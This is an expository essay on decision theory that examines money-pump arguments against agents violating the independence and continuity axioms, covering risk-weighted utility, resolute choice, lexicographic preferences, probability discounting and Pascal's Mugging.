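Not every independence pump works on every such agent. Squared weights can't produce the ticket holder's preferences, because halving a chance divides its weight by four whether the chance starts at 1 or at two thirds. But an agent does have those preferences if its weight is the average of p and p² and u($3M) is 2.6. It values $1 million at 1 and the coin toss at 0.975, but it values the one-in-three chance of $3 million at 0.578 and the two-in-three chance of $1 million at 0.556.

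### Why Buchak thinks the preferences are reasonable

Buchak points out that L3 and L4 have the same worst result and nearly the same chance of it, so one may as well try for the larger prize, whereas L1 has a far better worst result than L2. Someone who reasons this way cares more about bad outcomes, and under the theory this is a consistent way of pursuing one's ends.

A review of Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* lists two other responses to Allais, both of which Buchak rejects. One is to call the preferences irrational, and the other is to describe the outcomes more finely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that ending up with nothing may be more frustrating after a 99% chance of a large prize than after a small chance of one. The two cases of getting nothing would then be different outcomes, and the preferences might fit expected utility theory.

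James Joyce argues that the Allais preferences could come from two irrational habits, overweighting losses and letting a problem's description determine what counts as a loss. Buchak accepts that this is true of some people. In a study by Oliver (2003), which replaced the money with health outcomes, 14 of 38 people had preferences of the Allais kind, and seven of those 14 gave reasons for both choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's explanation, and three gave a mixture. The study is too small to establish how common either kind of reasoning is, and Buchak's argument doesn't require most people to reason well.

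Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that a million dollars is itself a gamble over how one's life will go. When they model it that way, risk-weighted theory yields the Allais preferences only under assumptions they find implausible. Buchak replies that people take the prizes in a thought experiment at face value. She adds that $1 million mainly makes the worst lives less likely, which makes the Allais preferences easier to derive from the theory.

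Their exchange also reveals a practical disadvantage of violating independence. A risk-weighted agent can't replace a smaller gamble inside a larger one with a single number, as an expected-utility maximizer can, because the value the smaller gamble contributes depends on the rest of the larger gamble. It therefore has to know more about the possible results before it can choose. Buchak regards this as an advantage, because the final results are what matter to the agent.

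Buchak also argues that risk-weighted agents are not open to Dutch books, which Joyce disputes. The simplest attempt, buying a bet from the agent and selling it back at a higher price, does fail. An agent with squared weights and utility linear in money would pay at most $25 for a bet that wins $100 on heads, but would charge at least $75 to sell the same bet. It would turn down a heads bet or a tails bet at $40 if offered only one. If it foresees being offered both, it buys both for a sure gain of $20, because it knows that after buying one it will want the other.

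### Paying to avoid free information

Violating independence can cause problems for an agent even without a promoter. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any violation would lead the agent to turn down information in some situations.

Suppose the agent with squared weights must choose between L1 and L2, and someone offers it free information about the ball before it chooses.

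| What the agent learns before choosing | What it then chooses | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1M for sure | 1 |
| Whether the ball is one of the 89 | $1M if it is; otherwise a ten-in-eleven chance of $5M | 0.984 |
| Which of the three groups the ball is in | $5M on the 10 balls; $1M on the rest | 1.004 |

The agent would rather choose without knowing whether the ball is one of the 89, and would pay to avoid finding out. An expected utility maximizer would never pay to avoid free information, because at worst the information leaves its choice unchanged. The agent with squared weights could also ignore what it hears and take the $1 million, but it predicts that it wouldn't.

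The agent wants to know which group the ball is in. Schlee proves in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* that complete information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. Partial information, which is what people usually get from a medical test or a market report, can still harm such an agent.

A defender of the Allais preferences can reply that avoiding the news is reasonable for the same reason as preferring L1. If the agent heard that the ball was not one of the 89, it would give up a sure $1 million for a gamble that it now wants to avoid. This explains the refusal, but an agent that pays a fee to avoid the news still ends up with less than if it had listened and kept the $1 million.

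Some people may dislike partial news even when they have no decision to make. In *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, Dillenberger (2010) cites experimental evidence that people are more averse to a risk when they learn the result gradually. He models a decision maker who prefers to learn everything at once, and links this preference to Allais-type choices. Such a person does not treat a two-stage draw as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall chances, so they could also reject the dominance premise in the coin-toss pump.

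### Hammond's argument from decision trees

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derives independence without an exploiter or a payment. He considers a rule that selects at least one acceptable option at every choice in a decision tree, and imposes three conditions on it.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every logically possible finite tree.
- Consistency: what is acceptable at a node is the same whether one treats the rest of the tree as a new problem or as part of the original one.
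- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same probability distributions over results available, the rule must lead to the same distributions in both.

Consequentialism and consistency together imply independence. In one tree, the agent chooses directly between ApC (A with probability p, otherwise C) and BpC. In another, chance first gives it C with probability 1 − p, and otherwise the agent chooses between A and B. Both trees make ApC and BpC available, so by consequentialism the agent must end up with the same one in each. By consistency, its choice between A and B in the second tree must match its choice in a tree that offers only A and B. It must therefore choose ApC over BpC exactly when it would choose A over B.

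An agent with foresight and Allais preferences satisfies consistency but violates consequentialism. The agent with squared weights ends up with L1 when given a direct choice, but with L2 when it must choose after learning whether the ball is one of the 89.

The three conditions also imply a complete and transitive ranking. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992) adds that the conditions don't imply expected utility theory, because a ranking that puts one result ahead of all others at any odds also satisfies them. Excluding that ranking requires a further condition, continuity.

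Anthony DiGiovanni, in the discussion of Grilo's summary of the theorem, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), objects that the theorem shows only that a complete ranking can represent the agent's behaviour, not that the agent should use one when it deliberates. Grilo agrees, and adds that when a rule accepts both of two options, the agent may be indifferent between them or may not rank them at all.

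That is true of a single pair, but the difference can appear in larger trees. The graduate would never pick the law job minus $1 from a list that also included the full-pay law job and the orchestra, but may end up with it after two swaps. The same results are available in both trees, so this difference in what the graduate may end up with violates consequentialism. If the graduate avoids this by remembering the job they gave up, they violate consistency instead.

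Hammond calls consistency almost a tautology, since an agent that reaches a node faces only what remains of the tree. Critics such as Mark Machina and Edward McClennen allow past risks or plans to affect the agent's choice there. Hammond answers that if a past resolution matters, it belongs in the description of the results. The domain condition is also demanding for practical purposes, because it includes trees that nobody will ever face. The theorem therefore does not show how often a violation will leave an agent worse off.

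### Giving up independence or giving up completeness

The Allais and Ellsberg choices led many theorists to give up independence but keep ordering, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argues that dropping independence makes an agent's choices incoherent over time, and that we should give up ordering instead.

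The committee model of incomplete preferences supports this comparison. Each committee member maximizes expected utility, so if all of them prefer A to B, they all also prefer ApC to BpC. An agent that fits this model therefore never has the reversal that the promoter exploits. It may still forgo a sure gain, as with Elga's two bets on rain, but it can prevent this by keeping to a plan, and doing so never requires it to act against a preference.

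The ticket holder has a harder time keeping to a plan. To keep the ticket without paying the promoter, they must refuse $1 million at offer 2, when they strictly prefer the money to the coin toss.

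## Does sticking to a plan remove the loss, and at what price?

The ticket holder can keep the ticket for free by deciding in advance to refuse both of the promoter's offers and then doing so. Edward McClennen defended this approach, called resolute choice, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

The plan works, but if the ticket is still valid after the wheel spins, the holder must turn down $1 million for a coin toss. At that point they would pay up to $100,000 to have the million instead. Before the spin, though, they value the ticket at up to $20,000 more than a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Much of the debate is about whether to judge the refusal by their preferences after the spin, which make it a loss, or by their preferences before it, which make it a gain.

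The professor with cyclic preferences can also escape by sticking to a plan. The upfront series works even on a professor with foresight, although McClennen, as Rabinowicz recalls, thought that money pumps work only on myopic choosers. In that series, the dean first offers to let the professor keep contract A for $15, then offers free swaps to B and then to C. Three plans avoid paying the dean, and each includes one step that the professor would rather not take.

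| Plan | Step that goes against a preference | Strength of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | Refusing C at the last offer | $20 |
| Take B | Refusing to pay $15 for A at the first offer | $5 |
| Take C | Refusing B at the second offer | $20 |

The professor also has no favourite among these plans, so they need some other way to choose one, such as picking at random. The ticket holder doesn't have this problem because their preferences are complete and transitive.

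### What each kind of chooser gives up

In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito works through an example of McClennen's with smaller sums. An agent prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Like the ticket holder, this agent violates independence.

The agent can enter a draw or take a fixed gamble that pays $2,401 with 34% probability and $1 otherwise. If it enters the draw, it has a 34% chance of getting to choose between $2,400 and the 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise it gets nothing.

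| Chooser | Enters the draw? | Choice after winning the draw | Overall chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | No | None | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Yes | 33-in-34 chance of $2,500 | 33% chance of $2,500 |

The agent likes the resolute chooser's result best and the naive chooser's result least. The naive chooser enters the draw to try for the $2,500, then changes its mind. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and settles for its second choice. Only the resolute chooser gets what it wanted at the start, but it must take a one-in-34 risk of getting nothing when it could have had $2,400.

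McClennen connects each of these results to a condition on rational choice. The naive chooser abandons its plan. The sophisticated chooser would take the 33% chance of $2,500 if it made a single choice at the start, but not if it chose in steps. The resolute chooser violates separability, because it turns down the $2,400 when following its plan but would take it if someone offered it the same two options outside the draw. McClennen proves that an agent that meets all of his conditions also satisfies independence. Anyone who rejects independence must therefore reject at least one of the conditions, and McClennen rejects separability.

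### Acting against a preference

Gustafsson replies that resolute choice is plausible only until one spells out how it works. Taken literally, it means following a plan even when one prefers not to. He considers this irrational because an agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about, which leaves no further reason to follow the plan.

Etchart-Vincent (2002) explains in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* that McClennen's defence treats the agent at different times as separate selves who gain by cooperating. If the ticket holder can't rely on themselves to refuse the million, they pay the promoter $5,000, and their later self faces the coin toss with $5,000 less. If they can, both selves are better off sticking to the plan, because the later self faces the same toss and still has the $5,000.

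Gustafsson replies to such arguments that the comparison no longer applies when the holder has to act. By then, the alternative to the coin toss is $1 million, not the coin toss minus $5,000.

Johanna Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) offers a better defence, which depends on what the holder ultimately wants. Suppose they want some gambles for their own sake, and not just for the prizes. Then taking the million at the second offer serves their aims at that point, but it is no longer clear that paying the $5,000 was a mistake, because it got them a gamble they wanted. Someone who values gambles this way might even take a sure prize that is worse than every possible result of the alternative, simply because it is certain.

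If the holder wants only the prizes, paying the $5,000 is a mistake, because it leaves them with less money however the wheel and the coin land. But if gambles are only a means to money, there is some freedom in how to choose rationally between them. In Thoma's example, the Cookie Monster cares only about eating cookies, and may either keep 40 cookies or trade them for an even chance of 100. Likewise, the holder may choose the coin toss over the million without going against anything they ultimately want. The argument therefore doesn't show, on either view, that they must give up the preferences that violate independence.

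This answers Gustafsson's objection if he is wrong to treat every preference between gambles as final. But it also weakens the case for the plan. If the holder may override their preference for the million, they may also override their earlier preference for the ticket, refuse to pay the $5,000, and take the million if they get the chance. Thoma accepts that refusing also avoids the sure loss. By the holder's initial ranking, refusing leaves them up to $15,000 worse off than paying the promoter would, but they don't have to turn down $1 million.

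The defence doesn't help the professor, whose preferences are between contracts rather than gambles. Refusing C to keep A goes against a preference about final outcomes. Thoma makes a similar exception for temptation, where a person's ranking of the outcomes themselves changes over time and resisting would mean choosing the outcome they now like less.

### Changing the preference or removing the choice

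An agent could avoid acting against its preferences by changing them when it adopts a plan. The professor would decide to keep A and from then on prefer A to everything else the dean offers. Gustafsson regards this as a victory for the money-pump argument, because if the professor has to replace their preferences to escape, something was presumably wrong with the original preferences.

He also argues that the decision tree should include changing one's preferences as an extra option, which may have a cost. If the cost is high enough, the professor will pay the dean instead. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that the professor's preferences are rational as they stand. But it also implies that the loss is limited, because if changing their preferences costs the professor $3, the dean can't charge more than $3 to go away. A professor who can adapt to a plan for almost nothing can therefore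 lose almost nothing to the dean, whether or not their original preferences were rational.

On another reading, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of ordinary plans, since someone who has decided to refuse an offer can still accept it. A defender can point to devices that do remove the choice. In the legend of Ulysses and the Sirens, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, so he can hear the song without needing willpower. In Etchart-Vincent's retelling, a myopic Ulysses listens and is shipwrecked, a sophisticated one avoids the coast, and a resolute one listens and then sails on.

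Like a change of preferences, a commitment device is an extra option that the agent may have to pay for. Thoma describes an agent with Allais preferences who pays a small fee to bind herself to the gamble she wants. The fee is a sure loss, because she could have had the same gamble for free by choosing it when the time came. The promoter's first offer is also a commitment device, since the holder pays $5,000 to ensure that nobody will offer them the million.

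### Caring about the plan itself

Some defenders of resolute choice propose that the agent has a second-order preference, a preference about which of its preferences to act on. The professor would still prefer C to A but would also want to be steadfast, and would act on that wish. Gustafsson objects that if steadfastness matters to the professor, it belongs in the professor's overall ranking, which is what the axioms are about. A defender can accept this and count keeping or breaking the plan as part of each outcome. At the last offer, the professor then prefers "A, as planned" to "C, after breaking my plan".

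In that case no preference is overridden, and it is no longer clear that the professor's preferences form a cycle. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake. The professor's reasons for planning to keep A no longer apply by the last offer, and having made a decision is not itself a new reason.

The best reason to stick to a plan is that breaking it can have consequences later. Etchart-Vincent cites the psychologist George Ainslie's idea that people control themselves with private rules, which work only as long as they are never broken. Someone who gives in today has less reason to trust themselves tomorrow. Even a defender of separability can accept this reason, because it concerns the future.

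How much reason an agent has to keep to a plan depends on what is at stake later. Suppose the ticket holder gets a ticket every year, and taking the million once would leave them paying the promoter $5,000 every year afterwards. They prefer the million to the coin toss by $100,000, so the fees would outweigh that preference only if they continued for more than 20 years. A holder with only one ticket has no later fees to avoid, and so lacks this reason to keep to the plan.

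### Risks the agent has already borne

The economist Mark Machina denies that the ticket holder has to resist any temptation. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he argues that such an agent has consumed a past risk, much as one consumes a meal, and that the risk still matters to what the agent wants next.

In his best-known example, a mother has one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. If only the remaining options mattered to the mother, she would prefer a new toss to handing over the gift after every toss, so neither child would ever get it. Instead, she tells Benjamin that he has had his chance.

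The ticket holder can reason similarly. If the ticket is still in play after the wheel is spun, they continue to count the one-in-three chance of nothing that they faced at the start. They therefore compare a two-in-three chance of $1 million with a one-in-three chance of $3 million, rather than $1 million with the coin toss alone. They prefer the chance of $3 million, so they turn down the million without acting against a preference or needing willpower. They also have no reason to pay the promoter at the start.

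Machina thinks it is a mistake to impose separability on these agents, because someone who rejects independence already denies that part of a gamble can be valued separately from the rest. Anyone who assumes this separation across time is therefore assuming much of what they have to prove. This is a serious objection to using the independence pump against a person with Allais preferences.

But sticking to the plan has drawbacks. Suppose someone else with the same preferences and wealth is offered $1 million or the coin toss without having faced the wheel. They take the million, while the ticket holder refuses it, although both now have exactly the same prospects. The mother can explain this kind of difference by fairness, which one could include in the description of the outcomes, but a ticket holder who cares only about money can't. The ticket holder also needs to know how far back to count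 past gambles, because if every gamble they have ever survived still matters, they can't value the coin toss without going through their whole history.

This defence doesn't help the professor. Nothing in the dean's offers depends on chance, so the professor has borne no risk that could change their comparison of A with C.

Machina and McClennen treat foresight and plan-keeping as rival approaches. Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, argues that an agent can combine them in what he calls wise choice. Such an agent rejects separability, so its later preferences may adapt to the plan it has adopted. But it also rejects resolute choice's assumption that carrying out a plan in steps is as good as carrying it out by a single choice. So before adopting a plan, it can ask whether it will follow through.

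Under wise choice, a ticket holder refuses to pay the promoter the $5,000 if she expects to be content with the coin toss, and pays if she expects to give in. This is safer than trusting every resolution, but it removes the loss only for agents whose preferences adapt.

### Breaking ties and overriding preferences

The graduate with a preferential gap between the law job (A) and the orchestra (B) needs much less resolve to keep to a plan, because doing so never requires acting against a preference.

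| Fault in the preferences | What the plan requires | How strongly the agent prefers the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B | Keeping B when offered A minus $1 | No preference |
| Cycle | Keeping A when offered C | $20 |
| Violation of independence | Keeping the coin toss when offered $1 million | $100,000 |

The conservative reading of resolute choice, which never overrides a preference, therefore protects the graduate but not the professor or the ticket holder. The graduate can also follow it without rejecting separability, while the other two have to reject separability, change their preferences or find something else to care about.

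Because of this difference, the ticket holder also needs a more reliable plan than the graduate does. Suppose the ticket holder trusts their plan and refuses to pay the $5,000, but then gives in and takes the million. In effect, they have had a two-in-three chance of $1 million from the start, which they rank up to $20,000 below the ticket. Paying the promoter would have cost them only $5,000. A graduate who departs from their plan loses a dollar, and has no preference that would lead them to do so.

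### Building an agent that keeps its plans

Most people are not very resolute. Etchart-Vincent notes that in the few experiments on the question, people tended to choose based on what lay ahead and to depart from their earlier plans. Even forming the intention to follow a plan can be difficult, as in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone offers you a large reward if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. But if you know you will have no reason to drink it when the time comes, it is hard to see how you can intend to.

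A designer can avoid this difficulty by building an agent that carries out its plans. Such an agent may have no way to accept an offer that its plan rules out, so Gustafsson's objection that a plan doesn't remove the ability to deviate has little force here. If the designer builds in this commitment before the first offer, an exploiter can't charge for it as an extra option. The agent's preferences may still be irrational by Gustafsson's standard, but the exploiter earns nothing from them.

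The designer then has to decide when the agent adopts a plan. An agent that plans before the wheel spins will insist on the coin toss, while an identical agent switched on just after the ticket has survived will take the million. The starting time alone determines which gamble the owner gets.

Choosing a plan can also take a lot of computation. A sophisticated agent works backwards and discards most options along the way, but Etchart-Vincent points out that a resolute agent can't use this shortcut and may have to compare a huge number of plans. If the agent can accept or refuse each of twenty offers in a row, there are already more than a million plans.

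The agent must also remember its plan. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* treats memory as a precondition of any commitment, and the designer of a built agent has to provide it. If a restart erases the plan after the agent has refused to pay the $5,000, the agent will take the million, as an irresolute ticket holder would. Machina's version requires a record of past risks rather than of the plan. A graduate's agent needs to store only the options it has given up.

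Finally, the designer needs a rule for which new information releases the agent from its plan. McClennen's requirement that agents carry out their plans applies only when they haven't learned anything new. If the agent hears that the promoter can no longer pay the $3 million, it should take the $1 million. But the result of the wheel is also new information, and it arrives just before the agent has to refuse the million, so an agent that reconsiders its plan whenever it learns something would abandon the plan at that point.

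A better rule would let the agent reconsider only when it learns something its plan didn't cover. The plan already covers what to do if the ticket survives the wheel, so the agent would reconsider only after something like the promoter's bankruptcy. But this rule gives an exploiter a reason to stage events the plan doesn't cover, because the agent would then choose again and follow its preference for the million over the coin toss.

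## What does an agent pay for ranking one concern above all others?

Keeping to a plan doesn't protect an agent that violates continuity, because a single offer can make it pay. An agent usually violates this axiom by ranking one concern above all others, so that no gain elsewhere makes up for even the smallest loss in that concern. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because they work like a dictionary, which orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

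### Utilities in an ordered list

A lexicographic agent has a list of utility functions, u₁, u₂ and so on, in order of importance. If Eₖ(X) is the expected value of uₖ under prospect X, then

X ≻ Y if and only if Eₖ(X) > Eₖ(Y) for the smallest k at which the two differ.

Someone who won't risk death for a second candy bar could have u₁ equal to −1 for death and 0 otherwise, and u₂ equal to the number of bars they eat. One bar without risk has expected utilities (0, 1), while two bars with a one-in-a-million risk of death have (−0.000001, 1.999998). One bar has the higher first number, so the second number doesn't matter.

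Melvin Hausner developed this theory for the RAND Corporation in 1952, and Nakamura credits the version published in 1954 as the first lexicographic extension of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. If preferences satisfy axioms like theirs but not continuity, an ordered, possibly infinitely long list of utilities represents them. Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a simpler proof. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* also describes how to keep a single utility function by taking its values from a number system that includes infinitely large quantities.

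### A fixed price for almost nothing

Gustafsson has one argument against agents that will pay for any chance of the best outcome, and another against agents that will pay to remove any risk of the worst.

Suppose an agent would rather have any chance of eternal life, however small, than $1,000. It has $900, and a seller offers it a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of eternal life in exchange for all of it. The agent prefers the ticket to $1,000 and $1,000 to $900, so it buys the ticket. It would pay just as much for a one-in-a-trillion chance. In this scheme, called the Lexi-Optimist Pump, the seller can make the chance as small as they like without lowering the price.

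The Lexi-Pessimist Pump works on the candy eater. They have two bars and a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, and an insurer offers to remove the risk for nine tenths of a bar. They prefer 1.1 risk-free bars to one, and one risk-free bar to two bars with any risk, so they accept the offer.

The middle option limits the price in both cases. The seller can be sure of getting almost $1,000, and the insurer almost one bar. But if no amount of money could make up for the first concern, any sum could replace the $1,000, and the seller could charge everything the agent owns.

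Both pumps assume that the agent's preferences are transitive. Gustafsson needs completeness and independence only to rule out other violations of continuity, such as a preferential gap between the middle option and some gamble on the other two. Someone who rejects the argument for completeness can therefore still accept that these two agents will pay.

### Why these are not quite money pumps

Both agents get something they want for their payment: one gets a chance of eternal life, and the other a slightly lower risk of death. If the seller can really grant eternal life, about one buyer in a billion will receive it.

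Gustafsson therefore needs a different premise, which he calls limit unexploitability. Under this premise, an agent shouldn't knowingly pay a fixed amount when the result is arbitrarily likely to be just a worse version of what it would have had by refusing the deal. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what one could have kept, but still finds it compelling.

The premise is less secure because no single purchase shows that the agent has made a mistake. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would also pay $900 for a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, if the prize were worth more than $900 billion to it. The lexicographic agent differs because it would pay $900 for any chance above zero. It can reply that any such chance is worth $900 to it, and the premise comes close to assuming that this can't be true.

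Gustafsson considers the objection that an agent might value eternal life infinitely more than money. Such an agent should pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small chance of eternal life, which he calls fanatical. But he allows that an infinite difference in preference may justify this, and he finds the argument from fanaticism compelling only if rationality doesn't permit such differences. Defenders of lexicographic preferences think rationality does permit them, so they are unlikely to be persuaded.

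Gustafsson gives an example of an agent that violates only continuity and is safe from any sure loss. The agent follows a rule called stochastic leximin, which prefers whichever prospect has the lower chance of the worst outcome. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of the next worst outcome, and so on. The agent's ranking of the outcomes themselves must be complete and transitive.

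Such an agent is safe from exploitation because its preferences satisfy independence. A plan that ranks highest at the start still ranks highest at every later choice, so the agent has no reason to abandon it. A plan that costs money in every event never ranks highest, because the same plan without the payment is better.

### One cent or everything

An ordinary agent and a lexicographic agent differ greatly in how much they will pay to avoid a disaster. The ordinary agent might value avoiding it at $10 million, while the lexicographic agent ranks avoiding it above any amount of money.

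| Risk removed | Most the ordinary agent pays | Most the lexicographic agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | $10,000 | Everything it has |
| One in a million | $10 | Everything it has |
| One in a billion | 1 cent | Everything it has |

An exploiter can also charge the lexicographic agent repeatedly by dividing a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster into a million one-in-a-billion risks and removing them one at a time. If the exploiter charges $1,000 for each, the agent pays $1 billion in total, assuming it has that much. That is $1 trillion for each disaster prevented on average. The ordinary agent would pay at most $10,000 in total, however finely the exploiter divides the risk.

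The lexicographic agent still has reason to spend its money carefully, because money can also serve its first concern. If a doctor can lower the same risk by one in 100,000 for $1,000, the agent goes to the doctor before the exploiter. The exploiter therefore has to offer a better rate than every other way of reducing the risk, or wait until the agent has used up the alternatives. The agent spends nothing on its lower concerns as long as anyone can sell it a further reduction in the risk.

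None of this is a loss by the agent's own ranking. The professor with cyclic preferences ends up with contract A minus $15 and would rather have A, but the lexicographic agent ends up safer, which it prefers to being richer. Only someone who gives the lower concerns more weight than the agent does can say that it has given up too much.

### When lower concerns never decide anything

The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* describes someone who cares about immortality first and the colour of their socks second. They prefer green socks to red, but this preference matters only when both colours leave them with exactly the same chance of immortality, which almost never happens in practice. If the shop with green socks is slightly further away, the longer walk adds a tiny risk of a traffic accident, so they buy red socks nearby.

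If the buyer can't tell which choice is better for their first concern, the post says, they should "keep thinking" rather than choose by the colour of the socks. The most plausible exception its author can imagine is a strict deadline, such as two online auctions for socks that end at the same moment. If the buyer still can't find a difference when time runs out, they may choose by colour.

The post concludes that dropping continuity changes little, because the lower concerns so rarely matter that an ordinary utility function for the first concern predicts nearly all of the agent's choices. That is correct as a prediction, but it also shows how much the agent gives up by ranking its concerns this way. The buyer cares about socks and money but acts almost exactly like someone who doesn't.

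The post suggests using a separate utility function that covers only everyday choices about things like socks and ice cream. This works if the agent can treat those choices as having no effect on its top concern. Since they usually have some effect, the agent has to decide which effects are small enough to ignore.

### Ignoring small risks

Suppose the agent ignores any risk of disaster below one in 100,000. It can then buy green socks, but it will also accept a one-in-a-million risk for $1. If it does this a thousand times, and the risks are independent, the chance of disaster is

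1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

The agent has earned $1,000. Even someone who valued avoiding the disaster at only $10 million would want about $10,000 for that much risk.

The threshold also doesn't stop the agent from paying extreme prices. When the risk is slightly above one in 100,000, avoiding the disaster still outranks everything else, so the agent will pay any sum to bring the risk slightly below that level.

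Some philosophers recommend a threshold for ordinary expected utility maximizers too, because of a problem that Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls probability fanaticism. An agent is fanatical if it would give up any sure gain for any nonzero probability of a large enough prize. Expected utility maximizers are fanatical if their utilities have no upper limit. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a small sum and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Even if there is only a one in a quadrillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, the offer is worth a thousand happy days on average. A lexicographic agent is more extreme, because the prize does not have to get larger as its probability shrinks.

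Monton argues that one ought to treat very small probabilities as zero, and Smith argues that one may. In *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024), Kosonen shows that an agent who does this violates both continuity and independence.

The continuity violation produces a near-pump at the threshold. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount and ignores any chance below one in a million. It has a 0.999999-in-a-million chance of winning $10 billion, which it treats as worthless. A seller offers to raise the chance to exactly one in a million. The added one-in-a-trillion chance is worth one cent to an agent without the threshold, but this agent now counts the whole chance and will pay almost $10,000.

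An agent could ignore chances of exactly one in a million as well as smaller ones. It can then avoid this particular violation of continuity, but it violates a closely related axiom, and the seller can still charge nearly as much. The agent could also discount gradually, shrinking probabilities just above the threshold without ignoring them. That lowers the price, but the seller can make up for it by offering a larger prize. Kosonen also mentions the reply that the threshold may be vague.

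Another problem is that the agent is indifferent between two gambles that are identical except that one pays less in an event it ignores. The agent could break such ties in favour of the better gamble, but the ignored event would then become a second concern that matters only when everything else is exactly equal, which again violates continuity.

### Paying to avoid a better offer

Kosonen considers the near-pump at the threshold less worrying than the agent's violation of independence. In the near-pump, the agent at least gets a slightly higher chance for its money, whereas violating independence makes it pay for nothing, as the promoter's ticket holder does.

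Suppose the threshold is 1% and the agent holds a ticket with a 1.5% chance of $100. If the ticket wins, the promoter will offer to swap the $100 for an even chance of $1,000. The agent would accept, because the even chance is worth $500. But before the draw, planning to accept the swap gives the agent only a 0.75% chance of $1,000, which it ignores. It therefore pays the promoter up to almost $1.50 not to make the offer, although it could have kept the ticket for free by refusing the swap. An ordinary agent would value the ticket at $7.50 with the offer and $1.50 without it.

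The usual defence is to decide in advance to refuse the swap. The agent then keeps $100 instead of taking an even chance of $1,000. Kosonen accepts that one might tolerate this. Refusing is much harder to defend in a version of the case with losses.

| | 98% of the time | 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble as it stands | gain $1 | 49% chance of losing $1 million, otherwise gain $1 |
| Gamble with an escape offer | gain $1 | gain and lose nothing |

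The overall chance of losing $1 million is 0.98%, so the agent ignores it and values the gamble at $1. It values the gamble with the escape offer at 98 cents, because it would take the offer if the 2% event occurred. It will therefore pay up to two cents to avoid the offer, which would be worth about $9,800 to an ordinary agent.

An agent that sticks to its plan can keep the two cents, but only by refusing to escape a 49% chance of losing $1 million. The loss could be any size, and the other prize could be arbitrarily small. Kosonen concludes that no reasonable theory would recommend this choice. The agent would also commit itself to the gamble beforehand if it could, so the problem remains even if nobody charges a fee.

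Kosonen tests a rule that forbids paying more for a plan that is available for less. The rule prevents the sure loss, but it doesn't apply to a ticket with very slightly different chances. The promoter can offer such a ticket, and the agent then pays a fixed fee for almost the same ticket.

Thresholds can also fail to exclude the long shots they are meant to exclude. In Kosonen's example, the threshold is just below 1%, and an agent judges each offer separately. It accepts a 1% chance of $10, with a loss of one cent otherwise. If it wins, it stakes the $10 on a 1% chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it stakes the $10,000 on a 1% chance of $10 million. Together, these bets give it a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, which it would have ignored if somebody had offered it directly.

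Smith and Monton, replying to another problem, propose judging similar choices together. That would help with this example and with the thousand small risks. It doesn't help with Kosonen's pumps, because the agent already takes its later choices into account. The agent also has to decide which choices belong together. If it includes every risk it will take in its life, the total may exceed the threshold, and then even the socks matter again.

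### A large but finite weight

An agent can restore continuity by giving its first concern a very large finite value V. It then pays at most V times the risk removed, so dividing a risk into smaller parts doesn't increase the total it pays. Since the agent now satisfies all four axioms, the money pumps that exploit violations of them don't work on it.

The value of V can be high enough to imitate an absolute ranking over a chosen range. To make sure that an agent never accepts a risk above r for a gain of up to M, one needs

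V > M / r.

An agent that values avoiding a disaster at more than $1 trillion will refuse $1 million if taking it means a risk of disaster above one in a million. It also weighs smaller risks in proportion to their size, unlike an agent that ignores risks below a threshold.

But an agent with a value this high must still often sacrifice its lower concerns in everyday life. If walking to the further shop adds a risk of one in 10 billion, the agent will go only if green socks are worth more than $100 to it. At a value of $10 million, it will go if they are worth more than a tenth of a cent. The lower concerns matter in ordinary life only if V is moderate, and then the agent will sometimes accept a risk that an absolute ranking would forbid.

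An agent that gives ever higher values to ever larger prizes can also be exploited, even if it gives one disaster a finite value. Kosonen imagines Satan offering Pascal a tiny chance of bliss for humanity, with fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth if the gamble fails. Satan returns every fifty years with the same offer, up to 20 million times. Whenever the chance of success turns out to be lower than Pascal thought, Satan promises to create more happy planets, and Pascal accepts. Pascal's preferences put no finite limit on the suffering he will accept, although he doesn't rank any one outcome above all others.

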